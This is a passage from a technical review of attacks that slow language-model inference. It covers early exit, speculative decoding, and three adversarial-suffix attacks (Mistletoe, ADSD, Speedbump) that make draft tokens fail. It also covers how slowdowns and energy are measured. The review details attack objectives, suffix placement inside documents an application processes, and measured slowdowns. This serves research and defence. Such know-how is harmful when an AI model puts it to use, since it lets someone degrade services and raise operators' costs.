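Coalson and colleagues also claim, with better support, that the more computation a model saves by exiting early, the more an attack can slow it down. A rule that allows exits after one or two layers exposes the operator to larger slowdowns than one that sets a minimum depth, regardless of how complex either rule is.

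### Early exit in text generators

CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling), published in 2022, applies a stopping rule to each output token separately. After each layer of the decoder, the part of the model that generates the output, it checks a signal such as the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens. If the gap is large enough, it outputs the most likely token and skips the remaining layers. The end of a common phrase may need only a few layers, while a name or number may need all of them.

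A model that generates text can exit early on each token, so an attacker has to delay many exits instead of one. Suppose a 24-layer generator normally uses eight layers per token, and an altered prompt sends 20 tokens of a 200-token answer through all 24. The average rises only to 9.6 layers, or 20% more decoding work. An attack could at most triple the work, and that would require the model to be uncertain about nearly every token. A customer who chooses the whole prompt might come closer to that limit by asking for text that is hard to predict, such as random strings, without having to search for an effective prompt. This is harder for someone who can alter only a few words of a document.

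The attacker would also need a different objective. Pushing the output toward a uniform distribution is easy with two labels, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens it would produce gibberish. Against CALM's probability gap, it would be enough to make the two most likely tokens nearly equal in probability, and either could fit the sentence.

When tokens exit at different layers, they also leave gaps in the KV cache. A token that stops at layer 8 has no stored results for layers 9 to 24, but a later token that goes deeper needs them. CALM fills the gap by copying the representation from the exit layer upwards. FREE, a design from 2023, postpones the missing computation and performs it for several tokens together when a later token needs the deeper layers. One difficult token can therefore trigger postponed work for several earlier ones. Total computation still cannot rise much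 above the amount needed to run every token through every layer.

CALM can set its threshold so that its output stays close enough to the full model's with a chosen probability. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) also aims for exit decisions that control risk and improve reliability. These controls limit errors but not computation. The safe response to an uncertain prediction is to run more layers, which is also what a slowdown attacker tries to make the model do.

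Some designs set the amount of computation in advance instead. Mixture-of-Depths (2024) places a small router before some layers to score each token. The k highest-scoring tokens go through the layer, and the rest skip it. When the model has the whole text at once, as in training, every text of a given length takes the same amount of computation. During decoding, the model cannot rank a token against those it has not written yet, so a small predictor or a score cut-off decides whether the token goes through. The share of tokens processed then matches the intended share only if the text resembles the training data. An attacker who raises the scores could in principle send more tokens through the layer.

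Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) runs tokens through the same block of layers a varying number of times. In one version, a fixed share of tokens continues at each repetition. In the other, a router assigns each token its number of repetitions at the start. Training encourages an even spread of these assignments, but nothing prevents the router from assigning many repetitions to most of the tokens in a particular request.

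LayerSkip (2024) trains a model so that its intermediate layers can produce usable tokens. If an operator stops every token at the same layer, the compute per token is fixed and no wording can delay the exit. The answers are less accurate, though, so LayerSkip can also have the later layers check the early tokens. This is a form of speculative decoding, and the compute it saves again depends on the prompt.

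The attacks on early exit with measured results are *SlowBERT*, WAFFLE and SAME, which all target models that label text. In 2023, Chen and colleagues left text generators to future work, noting that an attacker could both delay the exits and lengthen the output. The 2025 survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists attacks that make generators produce longer output, but none that target their early exits. The survey also omits WAFFLE and *SlowBERT*, so the lack of such attacks in its list is weak evidence that nobody has tried them.

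## Speculative decoding: how prompts make draft tokens fail

In models that write text, researchers have attacked speculative decoding instead of early exit. The large target model still runs all its layers when it checks the drafter's proposed tokens, but one pass can yield several tokens. The attacker therefore looks for text that the drafter predicts poorly.

### The draft-and-check cycle

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) independently introduced speculative decoding. The method saves time because decoding usually spends longer reading the model's parameters from memory than doing arithmetic, so checking five proposed tokens in one pass takes about as long as producing one. In the second paper's tests, the 70-billion-parameter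 model Chinchilla took 14.1 milliseconds per token, while its drafter took 1.8.

Each cycle has three steps.

1. The drafter continues the text by a few tokens, one after another.
2. The target reads all of these drafts in a single pass. This gives its own probabilities for the next token at every drafted position and at the position after the last draft.
3. The software goes through the drafts from left to right. At the first one that fails, it inserts a token chosen from the target's probabilities and discards the remaining drafts. If every draft passes, it adds one more token from the target.

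When one draft token fails, all the later ones are wasted because they were predicted to follow it. Suppose the text so far is "The museum opens at" and the drafter proposes "nine in the morning". If the target replaces "nine" with "noon", the words "in the morning" no longer fit. The target's probabilities for those positions are also useless, since it computed them with "nine" in the text.

With γ draft tokens, a cycle yields between 1 and γ + 1 tokens. The average over many cycles is called the mean accepted length. It includes the token that the target model supplies, so it cannot fall below 1.

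### The acceptance rule

When a model samples, it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Let p(x) be the target's probability for token x and q(x) the drafter's. The software accepts a drafted token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x)).

If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose the drafter gives "red" a probability of 0.7, "blue" 0.2 and "green" 0.1, while the target gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A drafted "blue" or "green" always passes. A drafted "red" passes with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, and if it fails, "blue" replaces it. "Blue" therefore appears with probability 0.2 as an accepted draft and 0.7 × (1 − 0.5/0.7) = 0.2 as a replacement. The total, 0.4, equals the target's probability for "blue".

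Leviathan and colleagues proved that speculative decoding, with any drafter, does not change the target model's distribution of answers. But this guarantee applies to the prompt as the target receives it, so if an attacker's suffix makes the target write a worse answer, speculative decoding reproduces it.

The overall chance that a draft token passes is Σ_x min(p(x), q(x)), the overlap between the two distributions. In the example it is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. A token can fail only if the drafter gives it more probability than the target does.

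Under greedy decoding, the target model always chooses its most likely token, and a draft token passes only if it matches. A tiny shift in probabilities can therefore cause a rejection. If the target's two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and a suffix reverses them, a draft token that would have passed now fails, although its chance of acceptance under sampling would hardly change.

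Some systems use a looser rule. *Medusa* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed "typical acceptance", which accepts any draft token to which the target model assigns a reasonably high probability. This rule accepts more drafts but no longer reproduces the target's distribution exactly.

### The cost of failed drafts

Suppose every draft passes with the same probability α, independently of the others. The third draft counts only if the first three all pass, which has probability α³. The expected number of tokens per target pass is therefore

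1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

With five draft tokens and α = 0.8, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33, or about 3.7 tokens. With α = 0.5, it is about 2.0.

Drafting takes time as well. If one step of the drafter takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, then

speed-up = (tokens per target pass) / (1 + cγ).

The table assumes five draft tokens per cycle and c = 0.05, so drafting adds 25% to each cycle. The last column compares the target's arithmetic per output token with that of ordinary decoding. The target processes six positions in every cycle, however many tokens the cycle yields.

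| Chance that a draft passes | Tokens per target pass | Speed-up | Target's arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.69 | 2.95 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 3.0 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.8 times |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 6.0 times |

An attack that lowers acceptance from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the speed-up from about 2.95 to 1.6, so each token takes nearly twice as long. If every draft fails, decoding runs at 0.8 times its ordinary speed, and the operator would do better to turn speculative decoding off. The extra time comes from running the drafter, since the target model makes no more passes than it would in ordinary decoding.

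Decoding slows most when the early draft tokens fail. If each of five draft tokens passes with probability 0.8, each verification pass produces 3.69 tokens on average. That average falls only to 3.36 if the fifth draft token always fails, but to 1 if the first always fails.

Longer drafts increase the possible slowdown. With ten draft tokens instead of five, the speed-up at α = 0.8 rises only from 2.95 to 3.05, but the worst case falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

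The formula is a fair guide, although real draft tokens are not accepted independently or with a constant probability. In one translation test, Leviathan and colleagues predicted a speed-up of 3.2 and measured 3.4. Their drafters were usually about a hundredth the size of the target and had acceptance rates between 0.5 and 0.9. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) uses the same formulas for a recent drafter that predicts several tokens. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, at a fixed cost per token, 80% acceptance would raise throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double it for Llama 3.1 405B.

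Speculative decoding speeds up some ordinary prompts more than others. With drafting, Chinchilla ran 2.46 times as fast when it wrote code and 1.92 times as fast when it summarised news with a similar sampling method. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that code contains many stock phrases that a small model can guess. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) also describes consistent differences in speed-up without an attacker.

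### Where the drafts come from

The original drafter was a separate small language model that reads the prompt itself. Jones and colleagues call this method SpS, for speculative sampling. Later designs attach the drafter to the target. Medusa adds a few small prediction heads to the target's last layer, each guessing a token at a different future position. Hydra lets the later heads take account of the earlier guesses. In the EAGLE family, a small network drafts from the target's internal representations. *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that combines representations from low, middle and high layers. Prompt lookup decoding (PLD) uses no drafting model. It finds a matching phrase earlier in the prompt and copies the words that follow it.

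Medusa, Hydra and EAGLE usually draft a tree of alternatives instead of a single sequence. If one head produces two candidates for the next token and another produces three for the token after it, the target can check all six combinations in one pass. The cycle still adds tokens from only one path to the answer.

A better drafter produces a larger speed-up for an attack to remove. On Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model, Li and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 1.92 times with a separate drafter and 5.51 times with EAGLE-3. The mean accepted lengths were 2.24 and 6.62 tokens, respectively.

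### Three attacks from 2026

Three groups published attacks on speculative decoding within six months. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) published *Mistletoe* in May, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced ADSD in July in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, and Jones and colleagues published Speedbump in October. Each attack adds a short suffix to the prompt. To find the suffix, it replaces tokens one at a time, using gradients to identify promising replacements and keeping those that most improve a score. The main technical difference between the attacks is the score they use.

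Mistletoe searches for a suffix that raises the average surprisal, −log p(x), of the drafted tokens under the target model. Lowering the probability of likely tokens tends to change the answer, so the search removes from its gradient the part that would most directly shift the target's predictions. It then discards any suffix that still shifts them by more than a fixed limit.

ADSD scores the disagreement that can lead to rejection:

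Σ_x q(x) × max(0, log q(x) − log p(x)).

In the colour example, only "red" contributes, because the drafter gives it more probability than the target does. ADSD gives more weight to the first tokens of the answer and subtracts a penalty for changes in the target's predictions.

Speedbump estimates the number of drafts that will pass in each cycle and tries to reduce it:

r_1 + r_1r_2 + r_1r_2r_3 + …,

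where r_i is the chance that draft i passes if all the earlier ones have. This gives the early drafts the most influence, since r_1 appears in every term. Speedbump-P estimates r_i by the target's probability for the drafted token, or for all the alternatives at that position in a tree. Speedbump-D uses the overlap between the two models' distributions.

| | Mistletoe | ADSD | Speedbump |
|---|---|---|---|
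| Suffix | 20 tokens, a new one for each input | 5 tokens, found on ten GSM8K problems | 20 tokens, one for each task and decoding method |
| Position | At the end of the prompt | After the marker that opens the model's answer | Inside the document or problem that the application processes |
| Access during the search | Target's gradients and the drafted tokens | Both models' full probabilities | Target's gradients, plus the drafted tokens (P) or the drafter's full probabilities (D) |
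| Target models | Vicuna 7B and 13B | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Vicuna 7B and 13B |
| Drafting methods | Medusa, Hydra and three versions of EAGLE | Separate drafter and EAGLE-3 | The same five as Mistletoe, plus SpS and PLD |

GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. Most of the tests also used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

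The position of the suffix determines who could carry out the attack. The news publisher mentioned earlier could use Speedbump if the summarisation service runs the expected model. A customer who writes the whole prompt could use Mistletoe, but would have to run a new search for each prompt. ADSD's suffix comes after the end of the user's turn, where neither a web page nor an ordinary chat message should be able to insert text. Wang and colleagues describe their attacker as able only to add text to a prompt, but their published template gives that attacker more control than most applications would.

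Speedbump's search takes a lot of computation. It runs for 400 rounds, tries up to 128 replacements per round and scores each replacement on 12 prompts, which adds up to as many as about 614,000 evaluations. The attacker can then reuse the suffix on any number of new articles.

### How far acceptance falls

Speedbump worked best on news summaries. The table gives the results of Speedbump-P on Vicuna-13B with greedy decoding, averaged over three searches. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches a human-written one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

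| Method | Tokens per target pass | Speed-up | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpS | 2.44 → 1.65 | 1.57 → 1.13 | 24.3 → 14.0 |
| Medusa | 2.11 → 1.34 | 1.52 → 1.05 | 24.2 → 8.6 |
| Hydra | 2.88 → 1.69 | 1.92 → 1.23 | 24.2 → 12.1 |
| EAGLE | 3.39 → 1.92 | 2.13 → 1.40 | 24.2 → 10.9 |
| EAGLE-2 | 4.08 → 2.63 | 2.42 → 1.76 | 24.2 → 15.6 |
| EAGLE-3 | 5.68 → 1.77 | 3.40 → 1.42 | 24.2 → 9.7 |
| PLD | 2.12 → 1.27 | 1.97 → 1.12 | 24.2 → 17.7 |

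With EAGLE-3, the target model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token, and the speed advantage shrank by a factor of 2.4. The effect was smaller on the other tasks. Averaged over the methods, Speedbump-P reduced the mean accepted length by 43% on news, 19% on GSM8K and 10% on HumanEval. Speedbump-D matched it on GSM8K and HumanEval but reduced the length by only 17% on news.

Results varied widely between searches. With EAGLE-2 on news, one of the three suffixes left the mean accepted length almost unchanged at 4.07, while the others cut it to 2.04 and 1.78. An attacker can run several searches and keep the best suffix, so the averages probably understate the threat.

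Jones and colleagues also tried the same suffixes on models that sampled their answers. Without an attack, speed-ups were lower for most methods, and several attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. On news, the speed-up fell from 2.78 to 0.96 with EAGLE-3 and from 1.32 to 0.90 with SpS. The worst single suffix reduced the SpS speed-up to 0.79, close to the 0.8 in the worked example. Both versions of the attack had less effect on Medusa and Hydra than under greedy decoding, probably because typical acceptance can accept draft tokens that aren't the target's first choice. These tests all ran one request at a time, whereas a busy service handles many together.

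ADSD's main test used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a separate half-billion-parameter drafter and ten drafts per cycle. On GSM8K, the suffix reduced the tokens per pass from 6.03 to 3.68 and raised the average time per answer from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds, an increase of 62.3%. Two more elaborate checking procedures, which judge drafts in groups instead of one by one, offered no protection, and time rose by 65% and 66%. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the increase was 35%.

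Mistletoe reduced acceptance in all 27 combinations of model, drafting method and task. The mean accepted length fell by an average of 27% to 29%, depending on the task. With EAGLE-3 on GSM8K, it fell from 5.95 to 2.79 tokens.

### Random suffixes

Jones and colleagues tested whether twenty meaningless tokens could slow a model without any search, using random suffixes drawn from the same pool of tokens. On GSM8K and news, these suffixes changed the mean accepted length by at most 0.04, so nearly all of Speedbump's effect on those tasks comes from the search.

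On HumanEval, the search added much less. A random suffix lowered EAGLE-3's mean accepted length from 6.36 to 6.05, and Speedbump-P lowered it to 6.02. In some cases, the searched suffixes for Medusa and Hydra were no better than random ones.

The random suffix used as a baseline for ADSD raised the time on GSM8K by 16%, about a quarter of the full attack's increase. A general-purpose suffix search that Wang and colleagues adapted to the task raised it by 37.5%. The random suffix also cut accuracy from 82.1% to 70.1%, more than ADSD did, so a drop in accuracy does not always mean a large loss of speed.

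Mistletoe has no random-suffix control, but one of its other tests partly serves as one. Sun and colleagues optimised a suffix only to preserve the target's predictions, without trying to cause rejections. This suffix still lowered the mean accepted length from 5.95 to 4.73, 39% of the full attack's effect. Much of the damage may therefore come from putting any strange string directly before the answer. In Speedbump's mathematics and news prompts, normal instructions come between the suffix and the answer, which may explain why random suffixes had so little effect there.

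### Comparing the objectives

Jones and colleagues put the scores from Mistletoe and ADSD into their own search and tested them on GSM8K with three drafting methods. Without an attack, the mean accepted length averaged 3.70. Mistletoe's score reduced it to 3.56, ADSD's to 3.42, Speedbump-P's to 3.09 and Speedbump-D's to 2.90.

One reason is that surprisal keeps rising even when a draft token is already almost certain to fail. Lowering the target model's probability for a token from 1% to 0.01% doubles its surprisal but barely changes Speedbump's score, so the search can raise that score more by attacking tokens that still pass.

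The distinctive part of Speedbump's formula, its emphasis on early drafts within a cycle, has weaker support. A plain average of the acceptance estimates did better, at 2.97 for P and 2.64 for D. The formula did better only when the researchers also gave more weight to the early part of the answer, which lowered P to 2.30 and D to 2.74. Disrupting the start of an answer seems to affect much of what follows.

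This comparison provides little evidence about the complete attacks, because Jones and colleagues borrowed only the scores and kept their own suffix position and their use of one suffix for a whole task. Mistletoe's score might do much better with a separate suffix for each prompt, as its designers intended.

### Transfer to other drafters and targets

An attacker may know which open-weight model a service runs but not which drafter it uses. Speedbump-P still works well in this case. Suffixes found against SpS lowered the mean accepted length of the six other methods on GSM8K by 1.20 on average, more than the 0.73 achieved by suffixes made for each method. They kept about 70% of the effect on news but had little effect on HumanEval.

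Mistletoe shows a similar pattern. Suffixes made against EAGLE-3 lowered Medusa's mean accepted length on a set of chat questions from 2.48 to 1.56, while suffixes made against Medusa itself lowered it only to 2.09. Both attacks lower the target's probability for the drafted tokens. If they do so by making the target write unusual text, any drafter would have trouble predicting it.

Speedbump-D depends on the particular drafter. Its SpS suffixes changed the other methods' results by at most 0.05 on GSM8K and news, but they transferred almost completely between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna because SpS used the same drafter for both. Speedbump-P kept only 12% to 43% of its effect when the target model changed, even though the two Vicuna models share a tokeniser. Attacking a closed model with current suffixes would therefore be difficult.

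ADSD's suffix also worked on other tasks without a new search. It reduced the tokens per pass by 33% on HumanEval and 20% on news summarization, but it harmed the output more visibly on these tasks. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 82.9% to 68.3%, and the summaries' ROUGE-L score fell from 20.4 to 4.3.

### Whether the answers reveal the attack

Both Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues describe their attacks as stealthy, saying that the slower answers look largely normal. Jones and colleagues found that most of the slowdown disappears when the search has to keep the answers normal. They added a penalty for shifting the target model's predictions and tested it on GSM8K with four drafting methods and both versions of Speedbump. In seven of the eight combinations, the strongest penalty restored 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy but also undid 66% to 95% of the reduction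 in mean accepted length.

A plausible explanation is that drafters learn to imitate the target on ordinary text, so an attack can easily make them fail by pushing the target into unusual output. If the penalty keeps the answer ordinary, the drafter can predict it again. But the researchers tried only one form of penalty, on one task, and chose the final suffixes by acceptance alone. A better search might find a better compromise between low acceptance and ordinary answers.

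Mistletoe's own figures do not support its claim to preserve output quality. In a test on GSM8K with EAGLE-3, the perplexity of the answers rose from 2.5 to 49.2. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a value of 49.2 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 49 equally likely options. The complete method did much better than the variant without output protection, which reached 334, but text with about twenty times the original perplexity is far from normal. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the mathematics answers were still correct.

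The limits on how far the suffix could shift the target's predictions were also very loose. The maximum shift, measured by KL divergence, was 5 on GSM8K, 7 on chat questions and 15 on HumanEval. In the usual units, a divergence of 5 makes the tokens the model would normally choose about 150 times less likely, as a geometric average, and a divergence of 15 makes them more than 3 million times less likely.

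ADSD provides the best evidence for a stealthy slowdown. Without its penalty, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.1% to 70.3%. With the penalty, accuracy was 80.2%, and the attack kept 91% of its reduction in tokens per pass. Jones and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

Even so, an answer with the correct final number can still look odd. In one published example, the answer opens with a fragment of computer code and then solves the problem correctly. In another, it opens with a stray phrase about converting and calculating. An automatic test that checks only the final number would miss both, but a person would probably notice the first.

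Part of the disagreement may come from the type of drafter. The one exception in the Speedbump tests was Speedbump-D against SpS, where it still reduced the mean accepted length by 12% to 16% under every penalty. SpS uses a separate drafter that reads the suffix, so the suffix can confuse the drafter while the target continues much as before. ADSD's main tests also used a separate drafter, and its score uses the drafter's probabilities. When Wang and colleagues ran their small drafter alone on an attacked prompt, it wrote irrelevant text about Android programming, while the full system still solved the problem. Medusa, Hydra and EAGLE draft from the target's internal representations, which makes it harder to mislead the drafter without also affecting the target.

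A service with a separate drafter may therefore face slowdowns that its users hardly notice. With an attached drafter, a large slowdown will more often come with strange or wrong answers. The evidence for this distinction is limited and comes mainly from one exception in one study and ADSD's results with an unusual suffix position. Operators can also look for a drop in acceptance or high perplexity in prompts, instead of relying on the answers.

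### Checking the reported slowdowns

Mistletoe's main result is that the speed-up falls by about half, but the timings behind it look unreliable. Dividing the mean accepted length by the speed-up gives the time of one cycle, measured in ordinary target passes. Every cycle contains a target pass plus some drafting, so this time should be at least 1. It is 1.25 in the worked example and 5.68/3.40, or 1.67, for EAGLE-3 on news in the Speedbump tests.

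For Medusa on chat questions, Mistletoe reports a clean mean accepted length of 2.48 and a clean speed-up of 3.26, which would mean that a whole cycle takes only 0.76 times as long as an ordinary pass. The clean speed-up exceeds the mean accepted length in 15 of Mistletoe's 27 combinations, but never in Li and colleagues' results for Vicuna-13B. For Medusa on GSM8K, Li and colleagues measured a speed-up of 2.23 at a mean accepted length of 2.64, while Mistletoe reports a speed-up of 3.39 at 2.51.

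The most likely explanation is that the software for ordinary decoding was slower than the target pass inside the speculative system, which would make every speed-up look too high. Some of the clean speed-ups also differ between two sets of results in the same paper, although the mean accepted length is identical. For example, Medusa's speed-up on chat questions is 3.26 in one set and 3.68 in the other.

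An inflated baseline alone would not exaggerate the percentage lost, because it would raise the clean and attacked speed-ups in the same proportion. But in the Medusa example, the speed-up falls by 55% while the mean accepted length falls by only 16%. Fewer accepted drafts can account for only a small part of that loss, and the paper does not explain the rest. The fall of 27% to 29% in mean accepted length is a safer measure of the attack, since it comes from counting tokens and passes instead of timing them.

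ADSD's times need a different check, because an answer with more tokens can take longer even at the same speed. Multiplying the average time by the average speed gives the approximate answer length in tokens.

| Task | Time per answer | Tokens per second | Change in implied length | Change in time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.05 → 42.29 s | 81.19 → 51.91 | 1.04 times | 1.56 times |
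| HumanEval | 13.14 → 31.77 s | 80.50 → 55.94 | 1.68 times | 1.44 times |
| News | 34.68 → 45.24 s | 37.72 → 30.57 | 1.06 times | 1.23 times |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the extra time comes from slower decoding. On HumanEval, answers are about 1.7 times as long and each token takes 1.44 times as long to generate, and these effects multiply to produce the 142% increase. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the rigid syntax of code, which a drafter normally predicts well. However, the longer answers explain more of it than the slower decoding does, even though ADSD was not designed to lengthen answers.

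The clean GSM8K figures imply about 2,100 tokens per answer, although the stated limit was 512. Comparing the clean and attacked runs is still useful if the same discrepancy affects both, but the absolute times may not be for single answers.

ADSD's result on EAGLE-3 is also hard to interpret. The reported tokens per pass fell from 3.93 to 0.91, but the minimum is 1 if the count includes the target model's own token. If the count excludes that token, the totals would be 4.93 and 1.91, a fall of 61%. Decoding speed fell by 77%, so something besides rejected drafts would have to explain the rest of the slowdown.

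## How added computation, time and energy are measured

Mean accepted length, the remaining token ratio and efficacy are all proxies for cost. Operators pay for GPU time and electricity, and neither rises in fixed proportion to rejected drafts, surviving tokens or extra layers. Researchers usually infer FLOPs from the proxy, running time from FLOPs, and energy from running time. Any of these inferences can be wrong, sometimes in the attacker's favour.

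### What each proxy leaves out

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates inference energy on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs by dividing it into four parts: arithmetic, reading the model's parameters from memory, writing to the KV cache, and reading from it during attention. The acceleration methods reduce different parts. Early exit avoids the arithmetic and parameter reads of the layers it skips, so the number of layers run tracks running time fairly closely. Token skimming reduces arithmetic, but the GPU still reads a layer's parameters if even one token is processed there. Speculative decoding reduces parameter reads but adds arithmetic, so the FLOPs count would rise even when the model runs three times as fast.

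Software can also keep processing tokens that the model has dropped, so that dropping them does not reduce computation. In the available versions of AdaViT and A-ViT, for example, the kernels (the small programs that a GPU runs) still process every token.

Padding has a similar effect. Suppose seven texts in a batch keep 10 of their 25 tokens and one altered text keeps all 25. The average is about 12 tokens per text, but software that pads the batch to its longest text processes 25 for every text, so the average token ratio greatly understates the work.

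### Arithmetic and running time

More arithmetic adds little time when a GPU has spare capacity. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama model with about a billion parameters on an H100. The model took 25.2 milliseconds to produce its first output token for one 512-token prompt, and 28.7 milliseconds for four such prompts together. Four times the arithmetic added only 14% to the time and 55% to the energy. On a GPU this underused, an attack that made the model process tokens it would otherwise drop would cause little delay, but dropping those tokens would also save little time.

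Running time can also grow faster than the number of arithmetic operations. When the same researchers lengthened eight prompts from 512 to 4,096 tokens each, the time rose from 45 to 1,176 milliseconds, a factor of 26. The number of operations grows only about tenfold, according to the per-layer formula given earlier. Memory traffic probably explains much of the difference. FlashAttention computes the same attention with fewer memory reads and writes. On a slightly larger Llama model, it cut energy per output token by 13% for a single 512-token prompt and by 52% for sixteen prompts of 2,048 tokens.

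Time rose much less than FLOPs in the DeSparsify attack on ATS, but much more than FLOPs in the translation attack that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested. For token skimming in text, Zhang and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relation between the remaining token ratio and the time per token. This suggests that dropping tokens in Transkimmer did save time on their machine, but they do not report how much longer the altered texts took to process.

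### How well FLOPs predict energy

In *Beyond FLOPs*, Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) tested whether FLOPs predict energy use. They made many compressed versions of a model that classifies computer code and measured the energy each one used on the same test set. For detecting duplicated code, FLOPs had no statistically significant relation to energy. One version needed 0.20 billion FLOPs and used 8,001 joules, while another needed 2.4 billion and used 4,423. For predicting security flaws, the relation was strong but had large exceptions. One version needed 1.16 billion FLOPs and used 41,122 joules, while another needed 5.27 billion and used 11,945.

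They then searched for versions with low predicted energy instead of low FLOPs. On duplicated code, this search cut the median energy from 5,356 to 3,605 joules even though the median FLOPs rose. The search brought no significant improvement on security flaws.

These tests compare models of different shapes. An attack changes the input to one model on one machine, so FLOPs should predict its energy use better, provided the software really skips the work. Even so, FLOPs alone are not enough to estimate energy. *SweetSpot* (2026), for example, starts from a formula based only on FLOPs, but Vellaisamy and colleagues describe the complete model as also covering memory.

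Lower-precision arithmetic does not always save energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 8-bit with 16-bit versions of the same models. In batches of 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. In batches of 65 to 256 requests, it used a median of 11% less. The extra steps for converting numbers used more energy than the 8-bit arithmetic saved until the GPU had enough work.

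### Watts and joules

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A GPU that draws 300 watts for two seconds uses 600 joules. If an attack keeps it at 300 watts for four seconds, the energy doubles while the power reading stays the same. In the tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, the most and least efficient settings differed by a factor of 447 in energy per token but only 2.8 in power.

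Power also depends on the phase of a request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model drew 559 watts in a run that was mostly prefill and 273 watts in one that went on to generate 128 tokens. A second of added prefill can therefore use about twice as much energy as a second of added decoding.

A GPU draws some power even when it is not computing. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured this idle power with a model loaded but nothing running, then multiplied it by the duration of each request. Idle power accounted for a median of 51.6% of the energy in the cases they broke down this way. Its share was 79.1% for single short prompts with short answers and 31.0% for large batches with long prompts and answers.

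Chung and colleagues measured energy per request for 46 models on H100 and B200 GPUs. On one B200, Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per output token in ordinary chat, or 95 joules per answer. On science problems that required long reasoning, it used 0.312 joules per token and 2,192 joules per answer, about 0.6 watt-hours. The reasoning answers were 11 times as long and took up more memory, which limited the batch to 128 requests instead of 512.

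Larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, because many requests share the parameter reads and the idle power. This factor is larger than the slowdown from most early-exit attacks, so researchers could easily confuse the two effects if the batch size differs between clean and altered inputs. Measuring joules one request at a time also overstates the energy each request uses on a busy server.

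### From 47% more computation to 28% more energy

No-Skim's largest reported effect was a 47% rise in the remaining token ratio. Suppose that computation rises by the same 47%, that 40% of a request's energy is fixed, and that the rest grows in proportion to computation. The 40% is an assumption, since nobody has measured this share for a skimming model. The energy is then

0.40 + 0.60 × 1.47 = 1.28

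times the original, a rise of 28%. With a fixed share of 31% the rise is 32%, and with 79% it is only 10%.

However, idle energy is fixed only if the running time is fixed. The fuller formula is

energy after / energy before = f × t + (1 − f) × c,

where f is the share due to idle power, t is the factor by which the time grows, and c is the factor by which computation grows. If the altered text also takes 47% longer, both parts grow and the energy rises by 47%.

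The right figure depends on what the GPU would otherwise be doing. If it would have been idle, it would still have drawn the idle power, so the attack adds only the 28%. If other requests are waiting, the altered text takes up GPU time that they could have used, so the operator should also count the idle power for that time.

### GPU sensors

Most studies read power from the GPU's own sensor through NVIDIA's NVML library or the nvidia-smi command. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) uses a common procedure, which samples the power every half second and multiplies the average by the running time. This is reasonable for answers that take many seconds, but a BERT classifier can label a sentence in a few milliseconds, so the whole run may fall between two samples.

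Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined more than 70 GPUs and checked some against an external meter. Power readings were usually accurate to within about 5%, or 35 watts on a card drawing 700 watts. Timing caused more serious errors. On A100 and H100 cards, each reading covered only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, and repeated runs of one program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. When the load switched on and off every 100 milliseconds, the errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays between repetitions, so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle, reduced this to below 5%. Yang and colleagues also recommend repeating a program many times and discarding the first readings, which partly reflect what the GPU was doing before the program started.

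The 5% error is almost perfectly proportional on any one card. Comparing clean and altered inputs on the same card is therefore sound, but comparing them across two cards could be misleading.

A running total of energy is better than occasional samples of power. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) reached this conclusion for a processor, where badly timed power samples could be wrong by 12%. For language models, Vellaisamy and colleagues take the difference between the GPU's cumulative energy readings at the start and end of a run, because power averaged over a second is too coarse for short runs. Very short operations still need an external sensor. *PowerSensor3* (2025) found that one NVIDIA card's instantaneous readings agreed reasonably well with those of such a sensor but were too infrequent to show fine detail, and that its averaged readings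 were useless for measuring a single kernel.

### The rest of the machine

GPU sensors don't measure the energy used by the CPU, memory and fans or lost in the power supply. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that GPUs typically account for more than 60% of a server's energy. Scaling up a GPU reading is not a reliable way to estimate the total. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tried this with simple regression and found average errors of 28% to 44%, depending on the model.

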